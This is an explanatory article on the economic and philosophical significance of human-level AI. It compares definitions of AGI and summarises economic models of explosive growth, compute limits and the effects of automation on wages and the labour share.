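# The economic and philosophical significance of human-level AI

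## What human-level performance means

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that does cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, writing, planning and judging what people want, about as well as humans do. Building it has been an aim of AI research since the field's founding conference at Dartmouth College in 1956. Researchers now usually use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system that reaches this standard across most or all cognitive tasks. Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper on military technology. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human performance in almost every domain.

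Human-level AI matters to economists because producing nearly anything requires some human thought, and the supply of that thought has so far grown only as fast as the number of educated people. It matters to philosophers because human beings are the only clear example of general intelligence, and a second example would bear on what minds are and what people are needed for. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) wrote that a system with every human cognitive capability would mark "a historic moment and a philosophical milestone". Other writers doubt that the human level is a meaningful threshold. Part of the disagreement arises because writers use "AGI" to mean different things.

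### Four definitions of AGI

Any definition of human-level performance has to specify how many kinds of task a system must do and how well it must do them. A system can easily meet one requirement without the other. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) gives the example of pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

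In its 2018 charter, OpenAI applied the term AGI to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system must work largely on its own and do better than people, not just match them. The charter doesn't specify which people. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) interprets the definition as a very high bar, around the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The paper also objects to using economic value as the measure. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence have no clear price, and a system earns nothing until someone deploys it, so a law or custom could prevent a fully capable system from meeting the definition. The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 put less weight on AGI, according to Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

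Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI instead. A "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and an "exceptional" one the 99th. These levels take into account the ability to learn new tasks but not physical work. Each task is judged against adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of literate, fluent people. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from DeepMind, defines AGI as the competent level. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg draws a similar line between "minimal AGI", which handles the cognitive tasks that most people can do, and "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognitive ability, up to creating new scientific theories and symphonies, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder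 Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

DeepMind's newer framework changes the comparison group. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system on ten faculties, including attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowing and steering one's own thinking), and ranking it against a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This makes the standard much easier to meet for specialist skills such as company accounting, which most adults lack. The standard is harder to meet in another way, because a system with even one weak faculty would not have a human-level profile.

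A large group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety based its definition of AGI on intelligence testing. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten domains, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test scores. Each domain is worth ten points, and a system must score 100 percent to count as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging lets strength in one domain hide a complete absence in another. This is a fair criticism of the partial scores, since a system with no lasting memory could reach 90 percent, but not of the AGI threshold, which requires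 full marks in every domain. Hendrycks and colleagues say they measure "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and they leave out specialised professional know-how.

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo says AGI exists once computers can do every kind of economically valuable work with some finite amount of compute, the computing capacity needed to run them. This includes physical work, done through machines that computers control, and the work of therapists and nurses. No other definition here requires such a wide range of work, but this one sets no limit on cost, so a program that needed a whole data centre to prepare one tax return would still qualify.

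Suppose a system can do every desk job, including accounting, as well as the median person in that job but not as well as the best. Suppose also that it cannot do physical work.

| Definition | Tasks | People it must match or beat | Has the system crossed the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Most economically valuable work | "Humans", not specified | No. It equals typical workers without outperforming them |
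| Morris and colleagues, competent level | Most cognitive tasks | Median adult with the skill | Yes, if it can also learn new tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten domains of ability | Well-educated adult | Unknown. It could do good accounts and still fail on memory |
| Restrepo | All valuable work | Whoever does the work now | No, unless more compute closes every remaining gap |

The choice of definition moves forecasts by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president,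 Greg Brockman, said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, neither named a definition or a test.

### Tasks, substitution and the labour share

Most economic arguments about AI use a task model, in which output comes from many tasks, each done by a person or a machine. In Restrepo's version, a person needs a given amount of time to complete one unit of a task, and a computer needs a given amount of compute. The compute needed differs from task to task and is infinite where no program can do the work. Better algorithms reduce it, sometimes from infinite to finite, and more chips increase the total compute available to the economy.

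Firms will therefore not always automate a task that machines can do. Suppose automating an hour of bookkeeping takes 10 units of compute, automating an hour of negotiation takes 10,000, and both jobs pay the same wage. Firms short of compute will automate the bookkeeping and leave the negotiation to people.

How much it matters that some tasks stay with people depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Suppose machine work doubles relative to human work, and each earns what it adds to output. If the elasticity is 2, the relative price of machine work falls by about 30 percent, and machines receive a larger share of income. If it is 1, the price halves and the shares don't change. If it is 0.5, the price falls by three quarters, so spending on machines halves relative to spending on people, and the scarce human input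 receives much of the gain. When the elasticity is below one, each input is hard to do without. A task that limits total output however well the others are done is called a weak link, or bottleneck.

The labour share is the fraction of income that goes to pay for work. Measured as workers' compensation divided by the value of output, it fell from 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 to 53.7 percent in early 2026 in the American nonfarm business sector, according to Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. It fell to a record low of 52.8 percent the next quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Most of the decline came before 2010, so AI cannot be the main cause. Measures that cover the whole economy and divide by national income are higher, near 60 percent.

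By a rough estimate, a quarter of income pays for cognitive labour, meaning work that people could in principle do through a computer. Official statistics do not separate this pay, so the estimate uses remote work as a stand-in. During the pandemic, the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman sorted American occupations by whether people could do them entirely from home. About 37 percent of jobs qualified, and those jobs accounted for 46 percent of wages. Applying that 46 percent to a labour share of 53 to 60 percent gives 24 to 28 percent of income. This may be too low because it leaves out the thinking that nurses, site managers and mechanics do, or too high because it includes some office jobs that depend on a client trusting a particular person. Still, it is a reasonable estimate of the income directly at stake if AI matches people at desk work and nothing else. If machines learn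 physical work too, as Restrepo assumes, the entire labour share is at stake.

### Copying

It takes about two decades to raise and educate an accountant, and some years more for them to become good at the job. The next accountant takes just as long, because nobody can transfer the first one's experience directly. A developer pays to train an AI system once, and each further copy costs only the compute to run it. Most of the large claims about human-level AI depend on this difference. If a system can do the job as well as the median accountant and compute is plentiful, people can run as many copies as they are willing to pay for.

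Genewein and colleagues call the property lossless replication. A copy carries over the memory as well as the code, so it starts work with everything the original had learned. Its owner can pause it, restore it from a backup or start another thousand for an afternoon. Copies can also pool what they learn at a speed that conversation and textbooks do not allow. (They share their faults too: a mistake that one copy makes reliably, all of them make.)

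The cost of running a copy of an AI system is falling fast. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the compute cost of a fixed AI workload to a quarter or less each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A second projection adds growing investment to these gains and has effective compute rising tenfold a year. After a decade, ten billion AI instances could run for each one that can run today, more than the human population. This projection deserves less trust because it requires hardware spending to multiply by 2.5 every year, or nearly ten-thousandfold over the decade, which no economy could fund. Genewein and colleagues show that costs would keep falling steeply without that growth in spending.

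Compute also limits how many copies of an AI system can run at once. Restrepo cites estimates that the economy's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations per second at their peak, and that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. By these estimates, the computers are equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. An AI system may need far more or far fewer operations than a brain for the same task, so the comparison is a poor guide to any particular job, but it shows why chip supply matters so much to the economics of AI. Genewein and colleagues add that more capable systems may each need much more compute, and that developers may use a large part of any new capacity for research instead of serving customers.

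### What AI could do in late 2026

By the end of 2026 the leading AI systems far outperformed most people at some cognitive work but were unreliable at other work that many office employees do every day. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to figures the AGI Society collected. On ARC-AGI-3, where players must work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game without instructions, it scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup and 99.9 percent in one that preserved its reasoning from step to step. It used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of the levels. It scored lower on practical computer work, with 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. Genewein and colleagues list other results from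 that year, including new mathematical proofs, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws, with draft repairs, in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

### The main arguments about the stakes

- Economic growth would accelerate, provided that machines can do nearly all the tasks that output needs and that compute keeps expanding.
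- Wages would fall behind output, provided that replacing a worker with compute becomes cheap.
- Growth would stay moderate, provided that some essential tasks resist automation and nothing else can make up for them.
- AI research would speed itself up, provided that new ideas do not become harder to find faster than AI adds researchers.
- Matching one person would change little by itself, provided that the important work depends on organisations or on the very best people.
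- A full match would show that machines can have minds, provided that a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of.
- Many people would lose a source of purpose, provided that purpose depends on being needed.
- Ordinary citizens would lose power, provided that governments and firms listen to them mainly because they need their labour.
- Some work would stay with people at any level of AI, provided that customers go on wanting a human being to do it.

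## The case that economic growth would accelerate

Income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2 percent a year for more than a century, through electrification, mass car ownership and the arrival of computers. Human-level AI could accelerate that growth. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, survey the economic models and conclude that fully automating production "would dramatically raise the growth rate". Growth is usually called explosive at 30 percent a year or more, the threshold Tom Davidson used in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. An economy growing at 30 percent a year doubles in less than three years, compared with 35 years at 2 percent.

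### Why people limit growth

A bakery can spend its profits on more ovens, but without more bakers each new oven adds less bread than the one before. An economy can likewise invest its savings in machines, which help earn the income to buy more machines, but it cannot buy a larger workforce. Most estimates today put the elasticity of substitution between machines and people at one or below. As long as it stays there, an economy that only adds machines runs into diminishing returns. Lasting growth in income per person has had to come from better methods, which let each worker produce more.

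Better methods come largely from researchers, and researchers are people too. In a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, and that much of the later work on AI and growth extends, the growth of productivity depends on how many researchers there are and on how hard new ideas are to find. Write A for the level of productivity and L for the number of researchers. A simple version is:

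growth rate of A = A^(−β) × L

β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as knowledge advances. If β is 2, an economy that doubles its productivity needs four times as many researchers to keep productivity growing at the same rate. Steady growth therefore requires the number of researchers to grow β times as fast as productivity. If β is 2 and the number of researchers grows with the population at 1 percent a year, productivity grows at 0.5 percent a year. If the population stops growing, productivity growth slowly falls toward zero. The increasing difficulty of finding ideas would explain why growth in the leading economies has stayed roughly constant although they employ many times more researchers than they did a century ago.

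### What changes when machines do all the work

If machines make all the goods and do all the research, output is AK, where K is the stock of machines, including computers, and A is how much one machine produces in a year. Research then depends on K instead of L.

1. People save a share s of output and spend it on new machines. The economy adds sAK machines a year to a stock of K, so the stock grows at the rate sA.
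2. The growth rate of A is now A^(−β)K. More machines push this rate up, and harder ideas pull it down. Call the rate a. It rises at the rate sA − βa.
3. Over time a settles into a fixed proportion to A. The two must then grow equally fast, and A grows at the rate a, so a = sA − βa. Solving this gives a = sA/(1 + β).
4. The yearly increase in A is its growth rate times its level, or sA²/(1 + β). It is proportional to A squared.

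Under ordinary exponential growth, the yearly increase is proportional to the level, so each doubling takes the same time. When the increase is proportional to the square of the level, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. Starting from a level A₀, productivity and output both become infinite after (1 + β)/(sA₀) years.

If the saving rate is 25 percent, each machine produces a fifth of its own cost in a year, and β is 2, the stock of machines at first grows at 5 percent a year and productivity at 1.7 percent, so output grows at 6.7 percent. Productivity doubles after 30 years, when output growth reaches 13 percent. The next two doublings take 15 years and seven and a half years. Output growth is then above 50 percent, and the model breaks down in year 60. Wear and tear on the machines would delay the breakdown, provided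 that savings initially more than cover the cost of replacing them.

A higher β delays the explosion but does not prevent it. With β at 10, the same economy takes 220 years to reach it. This is the most important feature of the result, because the usual objection to runaway progress is that ideas keep getting harder to find. That difficulty does prevent an explosion when people still make the goods. The table shows what happens with β at 2 and a population that grows by 1 percent a year.

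| Who makes the goods | Who does the research | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| People | People | Productivity grows at 0.5 percent a year |
| People | Machines | Productivity grows at 1 percent a year |
| Machines | People | Output growth keeps rising, but output is finite at every date |
| Machines | Machines | Output becomes infinite at a finite date |

Automating research alone raises growth surprisingly little here, because the machines that do the research are made from output that still depends on workers. (If β were below 1, the second row would also show explosive growth, so the result depends a good deal on β.) Automating production raises growth much more. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that double in number one year and triple the next.

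The mathematics implies that growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it, though no economist expects infinite output. One possible limit is that people who became very rich might stop saving. But Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about how people trade present for future consumption, saving could not fall fast enough to prevent the acceleration, because the return on each invested dollar would also be rising.

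They also argue that growth could begin to accelerate even if machines never became cheaper. Wages rise as the economy grows, so a machine that can do all human work at a fixed price will eventually cost less than human workers. If the machine costs twenty times a worker's pay today and pay rises by 2 percent a year, that takes about 150 years. AI progress would make it happen sooner.

### If output cannot buy compute

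Restrepo, whose task model the previous section introduced, also lets machines do everything, including science, and gets no explosion. Compute in this model grows at a fixed rate g. Output is proportional to compute multiplied by the level of technology, and technology advances as in the equation above, with compute in place of researchers. Technology can keep growing at a steady rate only if compute grows β times as fast, so technology grows at g/β. Adding the growth of compute itself gives:

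growth rate of output = g × (1 + 1/β)

If compute grows by 10 percent a year and β is 2, technology improves by 5 percent a year and output grows by 15 percent a year indefinitely, even if the population shrinks.

The two results differ because of a single assumption about what determines the supply of machines. In the explosive model, people spend a quarter of output on new machines, so an economy that doubles its output also doubles its yearly purchases of machines. Restrepo's model assumes, rather than derives, a fixed path for compute, so doubling output would not add any chips. In Restrepo's account, an explosion would require "an exploding amount of compute".

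Over a few years, the supply of compute may behave much as Restrepo assumes, because chip factories and power stations take time to build even when there is money for them. Over decades, reinvestment is the better description. Companies do buy compute with income, and they have room to buy more, since computers and similar equipment take less than 2 percent of American GDP, according to Trammell and Korinek. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect that once AI can do every essential task, the slowest-growing input will be physical equipment such as compute and robots. This bottleneck differs from labour because the economy can make more equipment.

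Restrepo's model has no explosion in the mathematical sense, but it can also produce growth that most people would call explosive. By the figures Restrepo cites, the world's computing capacity rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 26 percent a year with continuous compounding. With β at 2, the formula then gives output growth of 38 percent a year, well past Davidson's threshold. For that to happen, robots and energy would have to grow as fast as computing did, which they have never done.

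### Estimates since 2001

The argument took its modern form in Robin Hanson's 2001 working paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Hanson wanted conservative numbers, so the main model has diminishing returns to all inputs together and technology that improves at a fixed pace. Labour has a weight of 25 percent in production and computers a weight of 2 percent, while computer prices halve every two years. Without machine intelligence, the economy grows at 4.3 percent a year and doubles every 16 years. Once computers can do any human job, they take on labour's weight, so falling computer prices affect 27 percent of production instead of 2 percent. The economy then grows at 45 percent a year and doubles every 18 months.

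Hanson then changed the assumptions. If customers insist on human service for some jobs, so that human labour keeps a weight of 5 percent, the doubling time rises from 18 months to 27. The model is far more sensitive to how technology improves. When it improves with production experience instead of at a fixed pace, shifting just one percentage point of labour's weight to machines is enough to make the economy accelerate without limit. That sensitivity is a reason to distrust this version, since real economies have gone through much larger shifts without such acceleration.

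*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) distinguishes an economy whose growth rate rises forever from one that reaches infinite output by a certain date, and shows that the second kind of explosion does not always require complete automation. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly one, it requires only that the automated share of research tasks, divided by the share of production tasks still done by people, exceed β. If β is 2 and machines do three quarters of production tasks, automating a little over half of research tasks is enough. Jones has since marked a step in the published proof as wrong and credited Trammell with a correct proof, so the result stands. But it depends heavily on the elasticity. If the elasticity is below one, a few tasks that only people can do are enough to prevent the explosion, which is the basis of the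 case for moderate growth.

In a 2021 report, Davidson tentatively gave a 30 percent probability to explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives, according to Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). Erdil and Besiroglu identified three reasons to expect growth about ten times faster than today's: output would more than double if people, machines and ideas all doubled together, the AI workforce could expand very quickly, and automating many tasks within a short period would itself raise output sharply. They thought most of the nine counterarguments they examined were unlikely to be decisive, but concluded that high confidence in explosive growth was not warranted.

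The most recent argument is that progress in one field of research can offset diminishing returns in another. Better software helps engineers design better chips, for example, and better chips help research in other fields. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this technological loop with the economic one, in which higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation fitted to recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and only 5 percent of tasks in other sectors leads to a singularity, or infinite output in the model, within six years. Earlier models needed far more automation to produce this result. This is the most dramatic of these estimates and also the least secure, because it assumes that AI research will maintain returns seen only while investment was rising fast.

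Some critics agree that AI would accelerate growth, but by less than proponents claim. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* expects AI to speed up science and technology, but considers growth orders of magnitude lower more likely. It criticizes the equation Y = AK, which Davidson uses, as do Erdil and Besiroglu. In this equation, the millionth robot adds as much to output as the first. That assumption is reasonable if robots can do every job and raw materials are plentiful, but much less so if either condition fails.

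### Energy, land and regulation

The most familiar objection is that machines need energy, metals and land. Trammell and Korinek reply that natural resources now receive less than 5 percent of income and that this share is not noticeably rising. They calculate how a 5 percent resource share would affect growth if production were automated and better technology could make up for scarce land about as easily as it does now. Machines would then receive 95 percent of income instead of about 33 percent. Each improvement in technology raises output, which pays for more machines, which raise output again, and this multiplier would grow from 1.5 to 20. An economy whose technology improves by 1 percent a year would therefore grow at 20 percent a year instead of 1.5 percent. Scarce land would prevent growth from accelerating forever in this case, but if machines also did the research, growth would still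 accelerate without limit.

The economy appears to be far from its physical limits. Trammell and Korinek note that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. But if energy use grew in step with output, a five-thousandfold increase would take almost 290 years at 3 percent growth and only 32 years at 30 percent. Trammell and Korinek accept that scarce resources could eventually slow growth again, even under full automation. They expect a substantial period of acceleration first, and two or three decades of it would be enough to transform the world within a lifetime.

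Resources could also limit growth much sooner than these ceilings suggest. Firms find it harder to cut energy use at short notice than over many years, so a sudden rise in demand for power could hold back growth even where long-run supply is ample. Some essential processes also have little room for improvement. Aghion and colleagues contrast computers, which became about 100 billion times faster after the Second World War, with power plants, whose efficiency rose only modestly and is limited by thermodynamics. An economy can build more power plants, but each takes years and needs permission.

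People might also not want such growth. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that it could be catastrophic for the environment. AI might make factories far more efficient, but they expect increased production to outweigh the savings, as it often has when efficiency made goods cheaper. They propose caps on resource use. Their argument is mainly that explosive growth would be harmful, not that it is impossible, although the caps would prevent it if governments adopted them.

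Governments could slow automation by requiring a human doctor to sign every prescription, refusing permits for data centres or limiting the use of AI in research. The usual reply is that a country that kept AI out would fall far behind. If two countries started equally rich and one grew at 20 percent a year while the other grew at 2 percent, the first would be about five times as rich after ten years, and the second country's government would have to justify the gap to voters and military leaders. Strict rules in a few countries would therefore not be enough to hold back world growth. Coordinated limits among the handful of countries that make advanced chips might be, because every other country needs those chips. This makes regulation a stronger objection than limits on land or sunlight, and one that is much harder to forecast.

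Market incentives could also limit the acceleration. Firms fund research partly because an invention earns money until a better one replaces it. If AI produced replacements within weeks, inventing might no longer be profitable, and Aghion and colleagues describe a model in which innovation fades for this reason. This would weaken the research side of the argument, but robots could still build more robots. Trammell and Korinek show that when production is automated, growth accelerates even if technology improves at a constant rate.

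### The evidence from past growth

The stability of past growth is a problem for all these models. The twentieth century produced a series of new general-purpose technologies, and computers automated an enormous amount of calculation, yet growth in the leading economies did not speed up. Proponents answer that earlier machines always left people with essential work. A tractor still needed a driver, and a spreadsheet needed someone to decide what to put in it. The effects of automating 90 percent of tasks may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of automating all of them. That is a fair answer, but it also means that the past cannot confirm the prediction, because every economy so far has needed workers.

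In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, looked for early signs that growth would accelerate. His test depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs. If it replaces them easily, firms should shift their spending towards computers as computers become cheaper. Computers should then make up a fast-growing part of the capital stock, productivity growth should pick up, and capital's share of income should climb towards 100 percent. Nordhaus found productivity growth slowing and concluded that the singularity was not near, although two of his seven indicators pointed towards one, by Futurism's count.

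Trammell and Korinek report that extending the analysis to 2025 leads to the same conclusions: growth is not rising, and any increase in capital's share is modest and has other plausible causes. The American labour share has long been falling, which is the direction Nordhaus's test requires, but most of the fall predates modern AI, and the share is still above 50 percent, far from zero.

These tests are good evidence that computers have not yet become a general replacement for workers, but weaker evidence about what would happen if AI became one, because Nordhaus measured an economy in which it had not. How much warning economists would get from the data depends on which work machines take over first. Trammell and Korinek argue that if AI automates research before much else, ordinary economic statistics could look normal until shortly before growth took off. If robots begin to build robots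 first, the change should show up early in the industries that make robots. One of the two has examined the supply chains for robots and computer equipment and found little sign of this change.

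## The case that wages would fall behind output

Faster growth would raise most people's pay only if workers kept receiving a substantial part of what the economy produces, as they have for the past two centuries. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, attributes this to the scarcity of labour. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was the scarce input, and the population grew until wages barely covered survival. In industrial economies labour became scarce instead, and average pay in advanced countries rose about twentyfold along with output. If machines could do everything that workers do, labour would no longer be scarce.

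Total pay can rise even as labour's share of output falls. If output grew tenfold while labour's share dropped from 60 percent to 12, total pay would double. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) proves that in a competitive economy wages are highest at a particular labour share, which depends only on the amount of capital per worker. When labour's share is above that level, more automation raises wages while reducing the share. Most economic models of human-level AI predict that wages would fall behind output, but they differ on whether wages would also fall outright.

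### Bottleneck and supplementary work

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo assumes that AGI arrives and can also do physical work, and that compute grows without limit. The paper divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must grow for output to keep growing; otherwise its price rises without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, delivering goods, maintaining infrastructure and doing science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed quantity while output grows indefinitely, and its price does not keep rising. Examples might be arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

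Under these assumptions, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. Suppose only people maintained the power grid. As the rest of the economy grew, a shortage of maintenance workers would limit growth and raise their pay. Once their pay passed the cost of the compute and robots needed for the job, firms would automate it. The same would happen to every other bottleneck, because the price of the work would eventually exceed any finite cost of automating it. People could still do such work alongside machines, but growth would no longer depend on them.

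Supplementary work may never reach that point. A theatre might keep its human actors because the compute needed to replace them is worth more in a laboratory. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents this as a prediction that most human work will survive, but Restrepo calls it only an "intriguing possibility". Which jobs turn out to be supplementary depends on what people in the future want.

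### How compute would cap wages

In the earlier task example, an hour of bookkeeping took 10 units of compute and an hour of negotiation took 10,000. Suppose every business deal needs an hour of each, and 100 people can negotiate. As long as no program can negotiate, the economy can make at most 100 deals an hour, however much compute it has. Extra compute is therefore worthless, and the negotiators receive practically all the income.

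Once programs can negotiate, machines can complete a deal by themselves with 10,010 units of compute. A human negotiator saves 10,000 of those units, so hiring one has the same effect as adding 10,000 units of compute. Compute and labour now simply add up:

deals per hour = (compute + 10,000 × negotiators) / 10,010

With 1 million units of compute, the economy makes about 200 deals an hour and the negotiators earn half the income. With 100 million units, it makes about 10,100 deals an hour and the negotiators earn about 1 percent of the income. Each negotiator still earns about the value of one deal per hour, as before programs could negotiate, and all the growth goes to the owners of compute.

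Restrepo proves that the same thing happens in any economy where output doubles when all inputs double. Before AGI, compute and labour make each other more productive, as ovens and bakers do. When machines can do all the work and all of it is bottleneck work, the relationship becomes:

output = A × (compute + labour measured in compute)

Here A is the output that one unit of compute produces. Each worker counts as the amount of compute needed to replace them at the most compute-intensive task they can do, and the cost of that compute sets their wage. No firm would pay an accountant $40 an hour if it could rent the compute to do the same job for $30. Wages stay above zero because the compute that a worker saves always has another use. People in supplementary jobs that firms don't automate earn less than the compute to replace them would cost, since firms would automate the work if wages reached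 that level.

To apply this to the whole world, suppose that 4 billion workers each do the equivalent of 10¹⁶ operations a second, the low end of the range Restrepo cites for a human brain. Together they supply 4 × 10²⁵. Once machines do all the bottleneck work, labour's share is at most:

4 × 10²⁵ / (compute + 4 × 10²⁵)

Labour earns half of income when the world's computers match the workforce's computing capacity, and about 1 percent when they have 100 times that capacity. Restrepo's figure for today's computers, 10²¹ operations a second, is based on a 2023 estimate and is one 40,000th of the workforce's total. If computing capacity grew as fast as it did from 1980 to 2007, computers would need about 41 years to match the workforce and another 18 to reach 100 times its capacity. If it doubled every year, they would need 15 years and then another seven. These estimates are as rough as the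 comparison with brains. The formula also leaves out income from land, buildings and ordinary machines.

New technology could raise wages even as labour's share of output fell. In the version of Restrepo's model where machines also do research, each advance makes labour and compute more valuable in the same proportion. If β, which measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, is 2 and compute grows from matching the workforce to 100 times its capacity, technology improves tenfold. Wages also rise tenfold, but output rises about 500-fold, so labour's share falls from half to about 1 percent. If compute grew by 10 percent a year, this would take 48 years, and wages would grow by about 5 percent a year, more than twice the historical rate for incomes.

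Cheaper AI need not lower wages either. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for every task, each worker would save half as much compute, but each unit of compute would produce twice as much, so the wage would stay the same. Workers lose when their own jobs become cheap to automate but the things they buy do not become cheaper. If the cost of replacing an accountant fell by 99 percent and her rent stayed the same, she would be much poorer.

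### Whether total wages would still rise

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. Suppose a representative 1 percent of them moved to a zone without AI and worked as people used to. If a small copy of the old economy is as productive as the original, they would earn their old incomes there. The rest of the economy would lose their contribution, which in a competitive market equals their wages under AGI. If their old incomes were higher than those wages, the move would raise total output. But in a competitive market no such move can raise output, so wages under AGI must be at least as high as the old incomes.

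This guarantee covers only the total, so translators' pay could collapse as long as other workers gained enough to offset it. It also holds only if the zone needs no scarce input except people. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails when production needs land or energy, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Suppose people in the zone grow $1 million of food a year on land that they rent for $200,000. If a company that powers data centres offers $700,000 for the land, they can keep it only by matching the offer, which cuts their income from $800,000 to $300,000.

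Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, he argues, the sum of wages and rents would rise, and people own land just as they own their labour. This is reassuring for workers who own land, but tenants would pay the higher rents without receiving any of them.

### A smooth or a jagged transition

If compute is the main limit on automation, programs that can do a job exist for years before firms have enough compute to use them widely. Firms first automate the tasks that need the least compute. Workers gradually move to tasks that need more, and their pay dips temporarily during each move. By the time firms automate a worker's last task, the compute for it costs exactly as much as the worker, so there is no sudden loss. Total wages rise throughout this process.

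If algorithms are the main limit on automation, compute is already plentiful when someone discovers how to automate a task, so firms adopt the program at once. Wages in an occupation can then drop suddenly. Automating a worker's last task always causes a drop, because firms had been paying extra for work they could get done no other way. Workers whose tasks cannot yet be automated may meanwhile earn unusually high wages, which Lichtenberg compares to the pay of electricians who build data centres. Even total wages can fall for a time. Restrepo thinks the actual transition could combine the two, with automation limited by compute in some jobs and by algorithms in others.

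### Wages that rise and then collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) reaches a more pessimistic result. In its model, people accumulate machines of all kinds by saving. Technology automates tasks in order of how complex they are for a machine, starting with the simplest. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one.

Automation then affects wages in two opposite ways. When plentiful machines take over work from scarce people, output rises, and the tasks that still need people become more valuable. But automation also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which lowers their pay, and this loss eventually outweighs the gain. In one example with ten machines per worker, each as productive as a person at any automated task, wages rise until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent. By the time machines can do ten elevenths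 of tasks, the remaining tasks no longer keep everyone busy, so some people have to do the same work as machines, and everyone earns what a machine earns.

Saving can counteract this decline, because a larger stock of machines makes human workers scarce again. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios:

| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
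|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | They rise almost in step with output, which grows by about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail left over | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

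In the two AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18 percent a year while wages stagnate. With the values Korinek and Suh chose, wages can keep growing indefinitely if machines take over less than 18 percent of the remaining tasks each year. In the last scenario wages collapse and then recover, so a collapse would not prove that human labour had permanently lost its value, though workers would still have to live through the years before the recovery.

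A scarce natural resource makes the outlook for wages worse. When such a resource receives 10 percent of income, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and after 25 years workers are no longer scarcer than machines, because the resource limits how many machines are worth building. Automating research helps workers, since better technology raises the earnings of both people and machines. Slowing automation would also help them, but the economy would lose a growing fraction of its potential output.

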